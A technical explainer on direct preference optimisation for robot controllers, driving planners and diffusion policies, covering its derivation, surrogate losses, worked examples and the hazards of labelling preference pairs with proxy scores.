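# Direct preference optimisation for controllers, planners and agents, and the risks of labelling pairs with a proxy score

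## How direct preference optimisation works

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model from comparisons between its possible outputs. Each training example has one situation, two outputs and a label marking which output is better. Training raises the probability of the better output relative to the worse one, measuring each change against a frozen copy of the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced the method for language models in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) and tested it on film reviews, summaries of forum posts and chat replies. Engineers now use the same loss to train models that act, such as robot controllers, driving planners and software agents. For these models, the label usually comes from an automatic score instead of a person.

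Learning to act from comparisons is older than DPO. Rafailov and colleagues cite a 2014 article by Busa-Fekete and colleagues on direct policy search with preferences. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2023) takes an approach closer to DPO's. It trained simulated walking robots, a robot hand and a kitchen arm from human comparisons, with roughly 100 to 500 labels per task. Its method favours a policy whose actions are closer to those in the better of two recorded segments than to those in the worse. Later that year, *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) derived a loss for sequential decisions by assuming that people judge behaviour by regret, meaning how far each choice fell short of the best one available. Unlike these methods, DPO starts from a standard reinforcement learning objective that has an exact solution.

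### Policies, pairs and scores

A policy is a model that gives a probability to each action, trajectory or plan in a given situation. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, or of planned positions. DPO uses two policies, the one being trained and the reference policy, which is a frozen copy of that policy from before training.

*DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a driving planner that takes camera images, laser-scanner readings, the car's own motion and a navigation command as input. The planner chooses from a fixed list of trajectories, made by clustering recorded human driving, and gives each one a probability. To build a preference pair, the team draws several candidates for the same scene. The winner has the best combined score for safety and resemblance to the human driver. The loser has a poor safety score but lies close to the human's path or to the winner's.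 The safety score is the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS) from the NAVSIM benchmark, which simulates a trajectory and combines rule-based scores for collisions, staying on the drivable area, progress, time to collision and comfort.

For a robot arm, a candidate can be a whole attempt at a task. *GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses a vision-language-action model, a robot policy that turns camera images and an instruction into motor actions. The arm tries each task many times, and high-scoring attempts are paired with low-scoring ones. The score combines penalties that a language model wrote for each stage of the task, the log-probability of the attempt under the policy, and a bonus for success.

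Both numbers are proxy scores, automatic quantities that stand in for the designers' actual goal. The planner's goal is safe and sensible driving on real roads, but PDMS rates one simulated trajectory by five rules. A manoeuvre that frightens a cyclist without touching anyone may lose no marks. The policy learns only from the label, so when the score conflicts with the goal, training follows the score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) relate this hazard to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

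### From reward to a loss on pairs

Suppose that a reward function $r(x,y)$ gives each candidate $y$ in situation $x$ a number for its quality. The older route, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), estimates such a function from comparisons and then searches by trial and error for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

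averaged over situations. The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty for leaving the reference policy. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another; here it is the average, over candidates drawn from $\pi$, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The coefficient beta sets the price of that movement. The penalty has a practical purpose: an estimated reward is only trustworthy near the behaviour on which somebody collected comparisons.

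Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on RLHF, goes through the solution line by line. Writing out the KL term and dividing by minus beta turns the problem into minimising the average of

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}$$

The denominator is the reference policy with each candidate reweighted by its reward. It would be a probability distribution except that its values do not add up to one. Dividing them by their sum,

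$$Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta),$$

repairs that. The objective is then the KL divergence from $\pi$ to the normalised target, minus $\log Z(x)$, which no choice of $\pi$ can alter. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is the target itself:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$$

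For example, a car coming up behind a stopped van might have a reference policy that brakes with probability 0.2, keeps its speed with probability 0.5 and changes lane with probability 0.3. If braking has a reward of 1 and the other two actions have a reward of 0, the best policy with beta at 0.5 brakes with probability 0.65. With beta at 5, it brakes with probability 0.23, only slightly more often than the reference policy.

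The formula is seldom usable as it stands, because $Z$ sums over every possible candidate, and nobody can enumerate all sentences or all motor sequences. (A planner with a fixed list of trajectories is an exception. Shang and colleagues do score the whole list and train on a normalised target before they turn to pairs.) The step that makes DPO possible is to solve the same equation for the reward:

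$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

A candidate's log-ratio is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy, and its implicit reward is $\beta$ times the log-ratio. The implicit reward is positive if the candidate is more likely under the trained policy than under the reference policy, and negative if it is less likely. It differs from the true reward by $\beta\log Z(x)$, which is the same for all candidates in one situation but varies between situations.

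Comparisons enter through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives the probability that one candidate beats another as

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal rewards mean a coin toss; a gap of 1 means that the better candidate wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Only the difference of rewards matters. When both candidates belong to the same situation, each reward contains the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. What remains contains nothing but probabilities under the two policies. Maximising the likelihood of the observed labels, with $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser, gives the DPO loss:

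$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

averaged over the pairs. Four log-probabilities per pair are enough to compute it. Training needs no separate reward model and no fresh trials. According to Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, it keeps two models in memory where classic RLHF needs four.

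The gradient shows what each pair does to the parameters $\theta$. With $\hat r$ for the implicit reward,

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

A gradient descent step on the loss pushes the winner's log-probability up and the loser's down. Each pair's gradient has a weight between 0 and 1, which is large when the implicit reward ranks the pair incorrectly and close to 0 when the ranking is clearly correct. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could cause a language model to degenerate. With proxy labels, however, the weight can emphasise labelling errors. If a policy has learned from many sound pairs that braking is right, and the proxy score then mislabels a similar pair, the mislabelled pair gets a larger weight than the sound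 ones.

### One update by hand

This worked example uses the car behind the van. The policy has one adjustable number, a logit, for each of the three actions. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Training starts from the reference policy and uses a single pair, in which braking is preferred to keeping speed. Beta is 0.5, and the learning rate is 2, which is large enough to make the change in the policy visible.

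At the start all log-ratios are zero, so the weight is $\sigma(0)=0.5$ and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. The softmax total is the same for both actions, so it cancels in $\log\pi(y_w)-\log\pi(y_l)$ and leaves the difference of their logits. The gradient therefore changes only those two logits, by equal and opposite amounts. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024) derives this symmetry for a one-word classifier. The update raises the logit for braking and lowers the logit for keeping speed by $2\times0.5\times0.5=0.5$. Before normalisation, braking goes from 0.2 to $0.2\,e^{0.5}=0.330$, keeping speed goes from 0.5 to $0.5\,e^{-0.5}=0.303$, and changing lane stays at 0.3. Dividing each value by their sum, 0.933, gives the new probabilities. A second update with the same pair works the same way, except that the weight has dropped to 0.378.

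| Action | Place in the pair | Before | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | winner | 0.200 | 0.353 | 0.486 |
| Keep speed | loser | 0.500 | 0.325 | 0.210 |
| Change lane | neither | 0.300 | 0.322 | 0.303 |
| Loss on the pair | | 0.693 | 0.474 | 0.348 |

The lane change was not in any comparison and its logit stayed fixed, yet its probability rose and then fell most of the way back. In the first update, the loser's probability fell by 0.175 and the winner's rose by only 0.153, so the difference went to the lane change. For small steps, the uncompared action's probability rises when the loser is more probable than the winner and falls when the winner is more probable. If there were a cyclist in the next lane, the first update would have made a dangerous action more likely even though the label was correct.

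With one logit per action, repeating the pair eventually moves all the probability to braking. The loss alone does not ensure this, because it depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. As *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out, it does not determine absolute probabilities or the rest of the distribution. An and colleagues had the same problem with their distance-based method, whose score did not change when a policy moved equally far from both segments, and added a correction for it. The cancellation in the example also requires both candidates to share the input to the softmax. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that in a sequence this holds only for the first element, because after that the two candidates have different histories.

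### What the derivation takes for granted

Computing the loss requires the probability of each candidate under both policies. A softmax over a list gives this probability directly, but some policies with continuous actions can only produce samples, so engineers have to use an estimate instead.

$Z$ also cancels only if both candidates come from the same situation. Suppose a robot arm starts one attempt with the cup in easy reach and another with the cup behind a box. The two attempts have different values of $Z$, so the subtraction leaves an unknown constant in the comparison. The policy may then learn to treat an easy start as good behaviour. Zhang and colleagues meet this condition by pairing attempts from the same initial state. Their formula writes $Z$ as a function of the trajectory, but it can cancel only if it depends on the initial state and the instruction alone.

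The labels should also follow the Bradley-Terry model, and labels from a score generally do not. A person who compares two nearly equal trajectories may answer differently on another day, and the resulting mixture of labels reveals that the rewards are close. A deterministic formula picks the same winner every time, whether the scores are 0.91 and 0.90 or 0.91 and 0. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that if one candidate always wins, the Bradley-Terry model can fit the labels only with an infinite reward gap, and the optimal policy gives the loser probability zero whatever the value of beta. Beta therefore stops restraining the policy where labels are most consistent. Stopping early helps in practice, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also propose a squared loss that aims at a finite gap.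 The Bradley-Terry assumption is probably the first one to worry about when labelling with a proxy score, because such labels break it by construction.

Noisy labels can also fail to fit the Bradley-Terry model. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that labels fit the model only if, for any three candidates A, B and C, the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A sum to zero. Suppose A beats B three times out of four, and B beats C three times out of four. The odds are 3 to 1 each time, so the model requires A to beat C at odds of 9 to 1. If A beats C only three times out of four, the ranking is still consistent, but no set of rewards reproduces these win rates. A larger network does not remove the error, because the model still describes the labels with one number per candidate.

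The closed-form solution's last assumption is that the policy can represent any distribution over candidates, which a network with shared parameters cannot do. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give an example with three actions worth 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single parameter $\theta$ that sets their probabilities in proportion to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Raising the probability of the first action therefore lowers that of the second, which is the best one. Training starts from equal probabilities, with labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but most of the pairs compare the first action with the third. The first usually wins, so DPO raises $\theta$. At $\theta=0.5$, the expected reward has fallen from 2.00 to 1.88, although the labels reflected the true rewards. Under the same restriction, maximising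 the reward with a KL penalty could not have produced a lower expected reward than the starting policy's. The result also depends on which pairs the data contain. If most of them had included the best action, the same loss would have moved the policy in the right direction.

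## Computing the loss when the output is an action or a trajectory

The DPO loss needs four log-probabilities, and how hard they are to obtain depends on how the policy produces its output. A policy that picks from a list or emits tokens already computes them. A diffusion policy, a common type for robots, generates actions easily, but calculating how probable an action was takes a lot of computation. For such policies, engineers replace the log-probability with a prediction error, which changes what the loss measures.

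### Lists and token sequences

For a planner with a fixed list of trajectories, such as that of Shang and colleagues, the log-probability of trajectory $a_i$ follows directly from the logits $z$:

$$\log\pi(a_i\mid x)=z_i-\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

One forward pass (one evaluation of the network) gives the log-probability of every trajectory on the list, so a pair requires two passes, one for each policy. An engineer can store the reference policy's logits and skip that pass later. However, the network has to score every entry against the scene, so computation grows with the length of the list. The car also can never follow a path that lies between two entries.

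Other policies write a motion as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model writes text. An arm with seven joint commands, each rounded to one of 256 values, needs seven tokens for one action. The log-probability of the sequence is the sum over its tokens:

$$\log\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{k}\log\pi(y_k\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{k-1})$$

A transformer can score a finished sequence in one pass, rather than the one pass per token needed to generate it, because all the earlier tokens are already known. A pair therefore takes four passes, since both sequences are scored under the trained policy and the reference policy. If the robot takes a new camera image before each action, every action needs its own pass, and the log-ratios are summed over actions as well as tokens. The physics of the scene cancels from the log-ratio because the chance that, for example, a cup slides after a given push is the same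 under both policies.

Summing the log-ratios over tokens is exact, but the total grows with length. If the trained policy makes each token 1% more likely than the reference policy does, the log-ratio is 0.07 for one seven-token action and 3.5 for fifty such actions. A beta that suits single actions can therefore be far too large for long attempts.

### Gaussian policies

A Gaussian policy outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each of the numbers that make up an action, and draws the action from that bell curve. Its log-probability is

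$$\log\pi(a\mid x)=-\sum_d\left[\frac{(a_d-\mu_d)^2}{2s_d^2}+\log s_d+0.92\right]$$

where 0.92 is half the logarithm of $2\times3.14$. Strictly, this is the logarithm of a density, which can exceed 1, but the loss uses only ratios. One pass per policy gives the mean and standard deviation for both candidates, so a pair again costs two passes.

If both policies have the same fixed $s$, everything except the squared distances cancels, and the log-ratio becomes

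$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)}=\frac{\|a-\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2-\|a-\mu_\theta\|^2}{2s^2}$$

The log-ratio is positive when the trained policy's mean is closer to the action than the reference policy's mean. For this type of policy, comparing log-probabilities is the same as comparing squared errors. Its size depends heavily on $s$. If an action lies 0.2 from the reference mean and 0.1 from the trained mean, the log-ratio is 1.5 with $s=0.1$ and 150 with $s=0.01$.

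Subtracting the loser's log-ratio from the winner's gives $(a_w-a_l)\cdot(\mu_\theta-\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})/s^2$. The loss therefore depends only on how far the policy's mean has moved from the reference mean in the direction from loser to winner, and it keeps falling even after the mean has passed the winner.

A bell curve also has a single peak. If half of the demonstrators steer left around a box and half steer right, the best-fitting mean goes through the box. Diffusion policies can represent both routes. Shan, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies*, compared their own method, which trains a diffusion policy, with contrastive preference learning on a Gaussian policy. With the larger of two preference datasets, the diffusion policy did better on four of six simulated arm tasks. It opened a drawer in 91% of attempts, compared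 with 79% for the Gaussian policy, but succeeded at bin picking in 76%, compared with 83%. The two methods also use different losses, so the policy type may not explain the whole gap.

### From likelihood to prediction error

A diffusion policy starts from random noise and turns it into an action over many steps. At each step, a network predicts the noise in the current noisy action, and the policy draws a slightly cleaner version from a Gaussian centred on the corrected value. To train the network, engineers mix a recorded action with noise and minimise the squared error of the predicted noise. The probability of an action is the total over all the denoising paths that end in it, and there are too many paths to enumerate.

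Flow matching is a similar method in which the network predicts a velocity that moves noise towards an action. The motion is deterministic, so each action has one path, but computing the action's exact likelihood requires solving a differential equation along that path. *FlowCPO* (2026) describes this as too computationally demanding to do during training. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook, notes that gradients taken through the whole sampling process can vanish or explode.

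In 2023, Wallace and colleagues introduced Diffusion-DPO, which avoids the problem for image generators. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* begins its derivation of the method by treating the whole denoising path, instead of only its end point, as the candidate. Each step is Gaussian with a known variance, so the path's log-ratio is a sum of differences between squared errors, as for a Gaussian policy, with one term for each of $T$ steps.

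The dataset contains finished images but not the paths that led to them. Ideally, one would average over all the paths by which the trained model could have reached each image, but sampling them takes a lot of compute. Diffusion-DPO instead adds noise to the finished image, as in ordinary diffusion training, and treats the noisy versions as if they had come from the path.

To avoid computing all $T$ terms, training picks one noise level at random and multiplies its term by $T$. Because $-\log\sigma$ is convex, the average loss over random noise levels is at least as large as the loss of the average (Jensen's inequality), so training minimises an upper bound on the path loss.

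Write $e_\theta(y)$ for the squared prediction error of the trained policy on a noisy version of candidate $y$, and $e_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ for the error of the reference policy on the same noisy version. The surrogate loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(-B\big[(e_\theta(y_w)-e_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w))-(e_\theta(y_l)-e_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l))\big]\Big)$$

averaged over pairs, noise levels and noise draws. $B$ is beta multiplied by $T$ and by a factor for the noise level, which engineers usually hold constant. A candidate on which the trained policy has a smaller error than the reference policy counts as having become more likely. The cost is four network evaluations per pair, the same as for a token sequence.

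*Linear-DPO* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same formula covers diffusion and flow matching, with velocity errors replacing noise errors in flow matching. As in ordinary DPO, the formula's gradient is the supervised training gradient on the winner minus that on the loser, multiplied by the same kind of weight.

### A pair worked through

Suppose that a flow-matching planner generates trajectories for the car behind the stopped van. The car brakes in the winning trajectory and keeps its speed in the losing one. Beta is 20, and the multiplier $B$ is half of that, 10. Each trajectory is mixed with noise at two levels, 20% and 80%, and both policies predict the velocity for each mixture. The implicit reward is 10 times the difference between the two policies' errors, with the trained policy's error subtracted from the reference policy's.

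| | 20% noise | 80% noise | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner, reference error | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Winner, trained error | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Loser, reference error | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Loser, trained error | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Winner's implicit reward | 1.4 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Loser's implicit reward | −1.0 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Difference | 2.4 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Loss | 0.087 | 0.693 | 0.263 |

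With the mean errors, the difference in implicit reward is 1.2 and the loss is $-\log\sigma(1.2)=0.263$, down from 0.693 at the start of training. In practice, training computes a loss for each draw separately, and the two losses average 0.390. The gap of 0.127 between this average and the loss at the mean errors is the slack in the upper bound.

The pair's weight in the gradient also depends on the noise level. It is $\sigma(-2.4)=0.08$ at 20% noise and 0.5 at 80% noise, so the same pair with the same label is weighted about six times as heavily at 80% noise.

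### What the substitution approximates

The prediction error comes from the evidence lower bound, which is never larger than the true log-likelihood. Raising this bound is a sound way to train on good examples alone. But DPO also subtracts the loser's log-likelihood, and replacing both log-likelihoods with lower bounds does not give a bound on their difference. Shan and colleagues note that the standard technique fails here because the two likelihoods enter the loss with opposite signs, which is why the derivation has to use whole paths.

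Using added noise instead of the real denoising path is a further approximation. Shan and colleagues justify it by assuming that the policy has converged on its original data, so that its denoising steps roughly reverse the noising steps, and that preference training keeps it near that starting point. The second assumption becomes less likely to hold the longer DPO runs. It is also weakest for candidates unlike anything in the original data, as bad losers often are.

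An alternative is to save the noisy versions when the policy generates the candidate. According to *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey, this is the main difference between Diffusion-DPO and D3PO, another method for image generators. Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026), in *RoDiF*, apply the idea to robots. They store every denoising step and add up the exact Gaussian log-ratios:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{path})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{path})}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{p_\theta(a^{k-1}\mid a^k,x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^{k-1}\mid a^k,x)}$$

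Here $a^K$ is the initial noise and $a^0$ is the finished action. Each pair requires $4K$ network evaluations instead of four. The method also requires a record of the denoising steps, which a human demonstration does not have. The sampler must draw at random, because a deterministic flow has no step probabilities.

Vatsa and colleagues argue that this removes the bias of the lower bound. It does so for the path, but the probability of the action itself would still include every other path that leads to it. They tested the approach on five simulated manipulation tasks, with a loss designed to tolerate some wrong labels. With clean labels, the share of attempts that passed an obstacle on the preferred side rose from 20% to 88%, while the share that sorted blocks in the preferred order rose only from 23% to 38%. They compared the approach with other preference losses but not with the noise-error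 surrogate, so their results do not show how much the bias matters in practice.

### From images to robots

Shan and colleagues applied the surrogate to control in 2024. They started from diffusion policies that imitated recorded behaviour and used a script to label pairs of segments from the same recordings. They compared the Diffusion-DPO loss with a version that has no reference terms and with their own method, which adds the ordinary denoising error on the whole dataset to the loss. The table gives the change in success rate or return relative to the policy before preference training.

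| Simulated task | Diffusion-DPO loss | No reference terms | Shan and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door | +22% | −42% | +40% |
| Open a drawer | +7% | −74% | +47% |
| Press a button | +61% | −100% | +59% |
| Two-legged walking | −89% | −95% | +75% |
| One-legged hopping | −34% | −98% | +65% |
| Running | −45% | −101% | +15% |

The Diffusion-DPO loss, which works for images, improved all three arm tasks but damaged all three locomotion tasks. A script supplied the labels, so inconsistent human judgement cannot explain the damage. Adding the denoising error to the loss forces the policy to keep reproducing the recorded behaviour. The reference terms in Diffusion-DPO don't do this, because they contain no trainable parameters and only shift where the sigmoid flattens.

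Flow matching requires one more conversion, from noise error to velocity error. If a noisy version is $(1-t)$ parts action and $t$ parts noise, the squared noise error equals $(1-t)^2$ times the squared velocity error. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) substitutes this into the Diffusion-DPO loss, which gives $B=\tfrac{\beta}{2}(1-t)^2$. In the paper's experiments, dropping the factor $(1-t)^2$ to make $B$ constant worked better. On one prompt set, the video model trained with the factor beat the original at matching the text prompt in only 28% of comparisons, although it scored high on visual quality. With a constant $B$, it won 68%. The reward model that labelled the training pairs also scored these comparisons, so the win rates are proxy scores too.

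Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlowPRO*, use the version with a constant factor for two-armed robots, so the implicit reward is $\tfrac{\beta}{2}$ times the drop in velocity error, as in the worked example. They add terms to the loss because plain DPO collapsed in their trials. The constant factor is chosen based on results. With it in place of the derived factor, the velocity error is a reasonable sign of how likely an action is, but the loss no longer follows from the likelihood argument.

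The surrogate also changes the meaning of beta. *Adjoint Matching* (2024) cites values between 2,000 and 5,000 for Diffusion-DPO on the Stable Diffusion image generators, while Vatsa and colleagues, who add up actual log-ratios, used 0.1 or 0.005. Part of the difference depends on whether the code averages or sums the squared error. Wu and colleagues give the example of a chunk of 50 actions with 20 numbers each, or 1,000 in total. Code that averages the error needs a beta 1,000 times larger than code that sums it.

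Li and colleagues report that large multipliers make update sizes so volatile that image models need learning rates around $10^{-8}$ and limits on the gradient. They also argue that the sigmoid weight fades too early for models that learn by regression, which need many small corrections. They replace it with a linear weight that never reaches zero. They tested only on images, so their results don't show whether the same change helps a robot.

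*Adjoint Matching* tested a flow-matching form of the DPO loss, using preferences from a reward model. It concluded that DPO was not competitive for training on the model's own samples unless the starting model was already good.

### Four ways to fine-tune a diffusion controller

*Maximize Your Diffusion* (Huh and Mohapatra, 2025) studies DPO, using the Diffusion-DPO loss, alongside three other ways to raise the reward of diffusion models for control. Reinforcement learning treats each denoising step as a decision and optimises the reward directly. Supervised fine-tuning repeats ordinary training on only the highest-scoring samples. Cascading trains a second diffusion model that takes one sample as input and generates a better one.

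The labels come from a Q-function, a learned estimate of the total future reward after an action. Huh and Mohapatra train it on recorded data using implicit Q-learning, then label the candidate with the higher estimate as the winner. The Q-function is therefore a proxy score, and it has to extrapolate when it rates newly generated actions.

Huh and Mohapatra apply reinforcement learning, DPO and supervised fine-tuning in turn, repeat the sequence until the gains level off after two or three rounds, and then attach the cascading model. Their tables give results only before and after the whole procedure, so they do not show how much of the gain comes from DPO or any other single method.

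For models that plan a sequence of future states, the average return rose by 43%, and its standard deviation across trials fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. The gains varied widely between tasks. One planner's score for one-legged hopping rose from 52.9 to 89.5 on medium-quality data, but its score on a kitchen task with partial demonstrations rose only from 38.0 to 40.1.

For policies that output actions directly, the tables also show two ways of choosing an action at test time. One averages eight sampled actions, and the other takes the sample with the highest Q-value.

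| Task | Averaged action, before and after | Q-function's choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block, state input | 0.42 → 1.00 | 0.71 → 1.00 |
| Fitting a square nut, expert data, state input | 0.32 → 0.55 | 0.60 → 0.95 |
| Fitting a square nut, mixed data, camera input | 0.30 → 0.45 | 0.58 → 0.89 |
| Two-armed transport, mixed data, camera input | 0.39 → 0.55 | 0.74 → 0.78 |

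In the last three rows, the original policy scored higher with the Q-function choosing among its samples than the fully trained policy did with averaging. If a usable value function already exists, it is therefore worth trying as a filter first, since that requires no change to the policy. In the nut-fitting tasks, training and filtering together did much better than either alone, but in the transport task training added only 0.04 to the filter's score.

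These scores come from the simulated tasks rather than the Q-function, so the improvement is not merely a higher proxy score. But the averages are probably too favourable, because Huh and Mohapatra left out some runs in which training collapsed, mostly during reinforcement learning.

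## Comparing single actions, segments or whole trajectories

A preference pair can compare two actions in one state, two segments of behaviour or two complete trajectories. The DPO loss works for all three, because the log-ratio of a longer stretch of behaviour is the sum of the log-ratios of its actions. The three kinds of pair differ in how much behaviour one label covers. If a robot arm fumbles a grasp, recovers and puts the cup on the shelf, a "better" label on the whole attempt raises the probability of every action in it, including the fumble. Labels on single actions avoid this, but they require an estimate of what each action was worth.

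### How log-ratios add up

From a start state $s_0$, a policy produces a trajectory $\tau$ of $T$ actions with probability

$$P_\pi(\tau\mid s_0)=\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The transition probability $P$ belongs to the environment, so it cancels in the ratio, as it did for token sequences:

$$\log\frac{P_\theta(\tau\mid s_0)}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau\mid s_0)}=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

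The normalising sum $Z$ cancels only under stricter conditions. With whole trajectories as candidates and a total score $R(\tau)$, the optimal distribution is

$$P^*(\tau\mid s_0)=\frac{1}{Z(s_0)}\,P_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau\mid s_0)\,e^{R(\tau)/\beta},\qquad Z(s_0)=\sum_\tau P_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau\mid s_0)\,e^{R(\tau)/\beta}$$

$Z$ sums over all trajectories that can begin at $s_0$, so two attempts at the same task from the same start share it. If $Z$ varied with the trajectory $\zeta$, the term $\beta\log Z(\zeta_w)-\beta\log Z(\zeta_l)$ would remain in the comparison. The equation would also no longer link the policy to the reward, because some choice of $Z(\zeta)$ would satisfy it for any policy and any reward. Zhang and colleagues write $Z$ this way in their formula for GRAPE, but this is probably a slip of notation, since their final loss is correct for $Z(s_0)$.

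The same result follows step by step, and this route also shows what random outcomes do. Let $V(s)$ be the highest expected future score from state $s$, after subtracting the KL penalty. The optimal policy satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}=r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}[V(s')]-V(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Adding this up over a complete trajectory gives

$$\beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=R(\tau)-V(s_0)-L(\tau),\qquad L(\tau)=\sum_t\big(V(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1})]\big)$$

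$L(\tau)$ measures luck, or how much better the states turned out than expected from the actions. Two attempts from the same start have the same $V(s_0)$, so it cancels when their scores are compared. In a deterministic environment $L$ is zero, so this comparison is exactly what DPO requires. In a random environment each attempt has its own $L$, which does not cancel. A segment that stops midway also has a term for the value of the state where it ends.

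### When the score depends on luck

Suppose a robot arm has to deliver a glass. If it slides the glass across the table, it scores 1 with probability 0.6, but the glass breaks with probability 0.4, which scores −5. If it carries the glass slowly, it always scores 0.5. Sliding has a mean score of −1.4, so carrying is better. The reference policy picks each action half the time, and beta is 0.1.

The formula for the optimal trajectory distribution gives sliding a probability of 98.9%, and the glass survives in almost all of those trajectories. No policy can achieve this, because the glass breaks in 40% of slides whatever the policy does. The formula reweights outcomes as well as actions, so its optimum may require control over chance events. The achievable policy with the highest expected score minus the KL penalty multiplies the odds of sliding by $e^{(-1.4-0.5)/0.1}=e^{-19}$, so it almost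 never slides the glass.

Preference pairs add another problem, because they record which candidate won but not by how much. If the engineer runs each action once per pair, sliding wins 60% of the pairs. *Contrastive Preference Learning* shows that, when the data repeatedly compare the same two actions, the loss is lowest when the fitted win probability equals the observed share of wins. For DPO this means

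$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{slide})/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{slide})}{\pi_\theta(\text{carry})/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{carry})}=\log\frac{0.6}{0.4}=0.405$$

At beta 0.1, the difference in log-ratios is 4.05, so DPO multiplies the odds of sliding by $e^{4.05}$, or about 58. The mean score falls from −0.45 to −1.37.

| Beta | Factor on the odds of sliding | Sliding after DPO | Mean score after DPO | Sliding under the best policy |
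|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58 | 98.3% | −1.37 | below 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69.2% | −0.82 | 2.2% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 60.0% | −0.64 | 13.0% |

A larger beta limits the damage but never reverses its direction. More pairs do not help either, because they only bring the observed share closer to 60%. Every label in the example is correct, and the problem would remain even if the score were the goal itself. If a broken glass deducted 5,000 points instead of 5, the fitted policy would be the same.

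### Averaging several rollouts

One remedy is to run each action several times from the same state and compare the averages:

$$\hat Q(s,a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}R(\tau_i),\qquad \tau_i\text{ starts in }s\text{ with action }a$$

The winner is the action with the higher $\hat Q$. The next table applies this to the glass, at beta 0.1.

| Slides averaged per label | Share of pairs that sliding wins | Fitted log-odds of a win | Factor on the odds of sliding |
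|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.41 | 58 |
| 2 | 36% | −0.58 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 13% | −1.90 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 8 | 1.7% | −4.07 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

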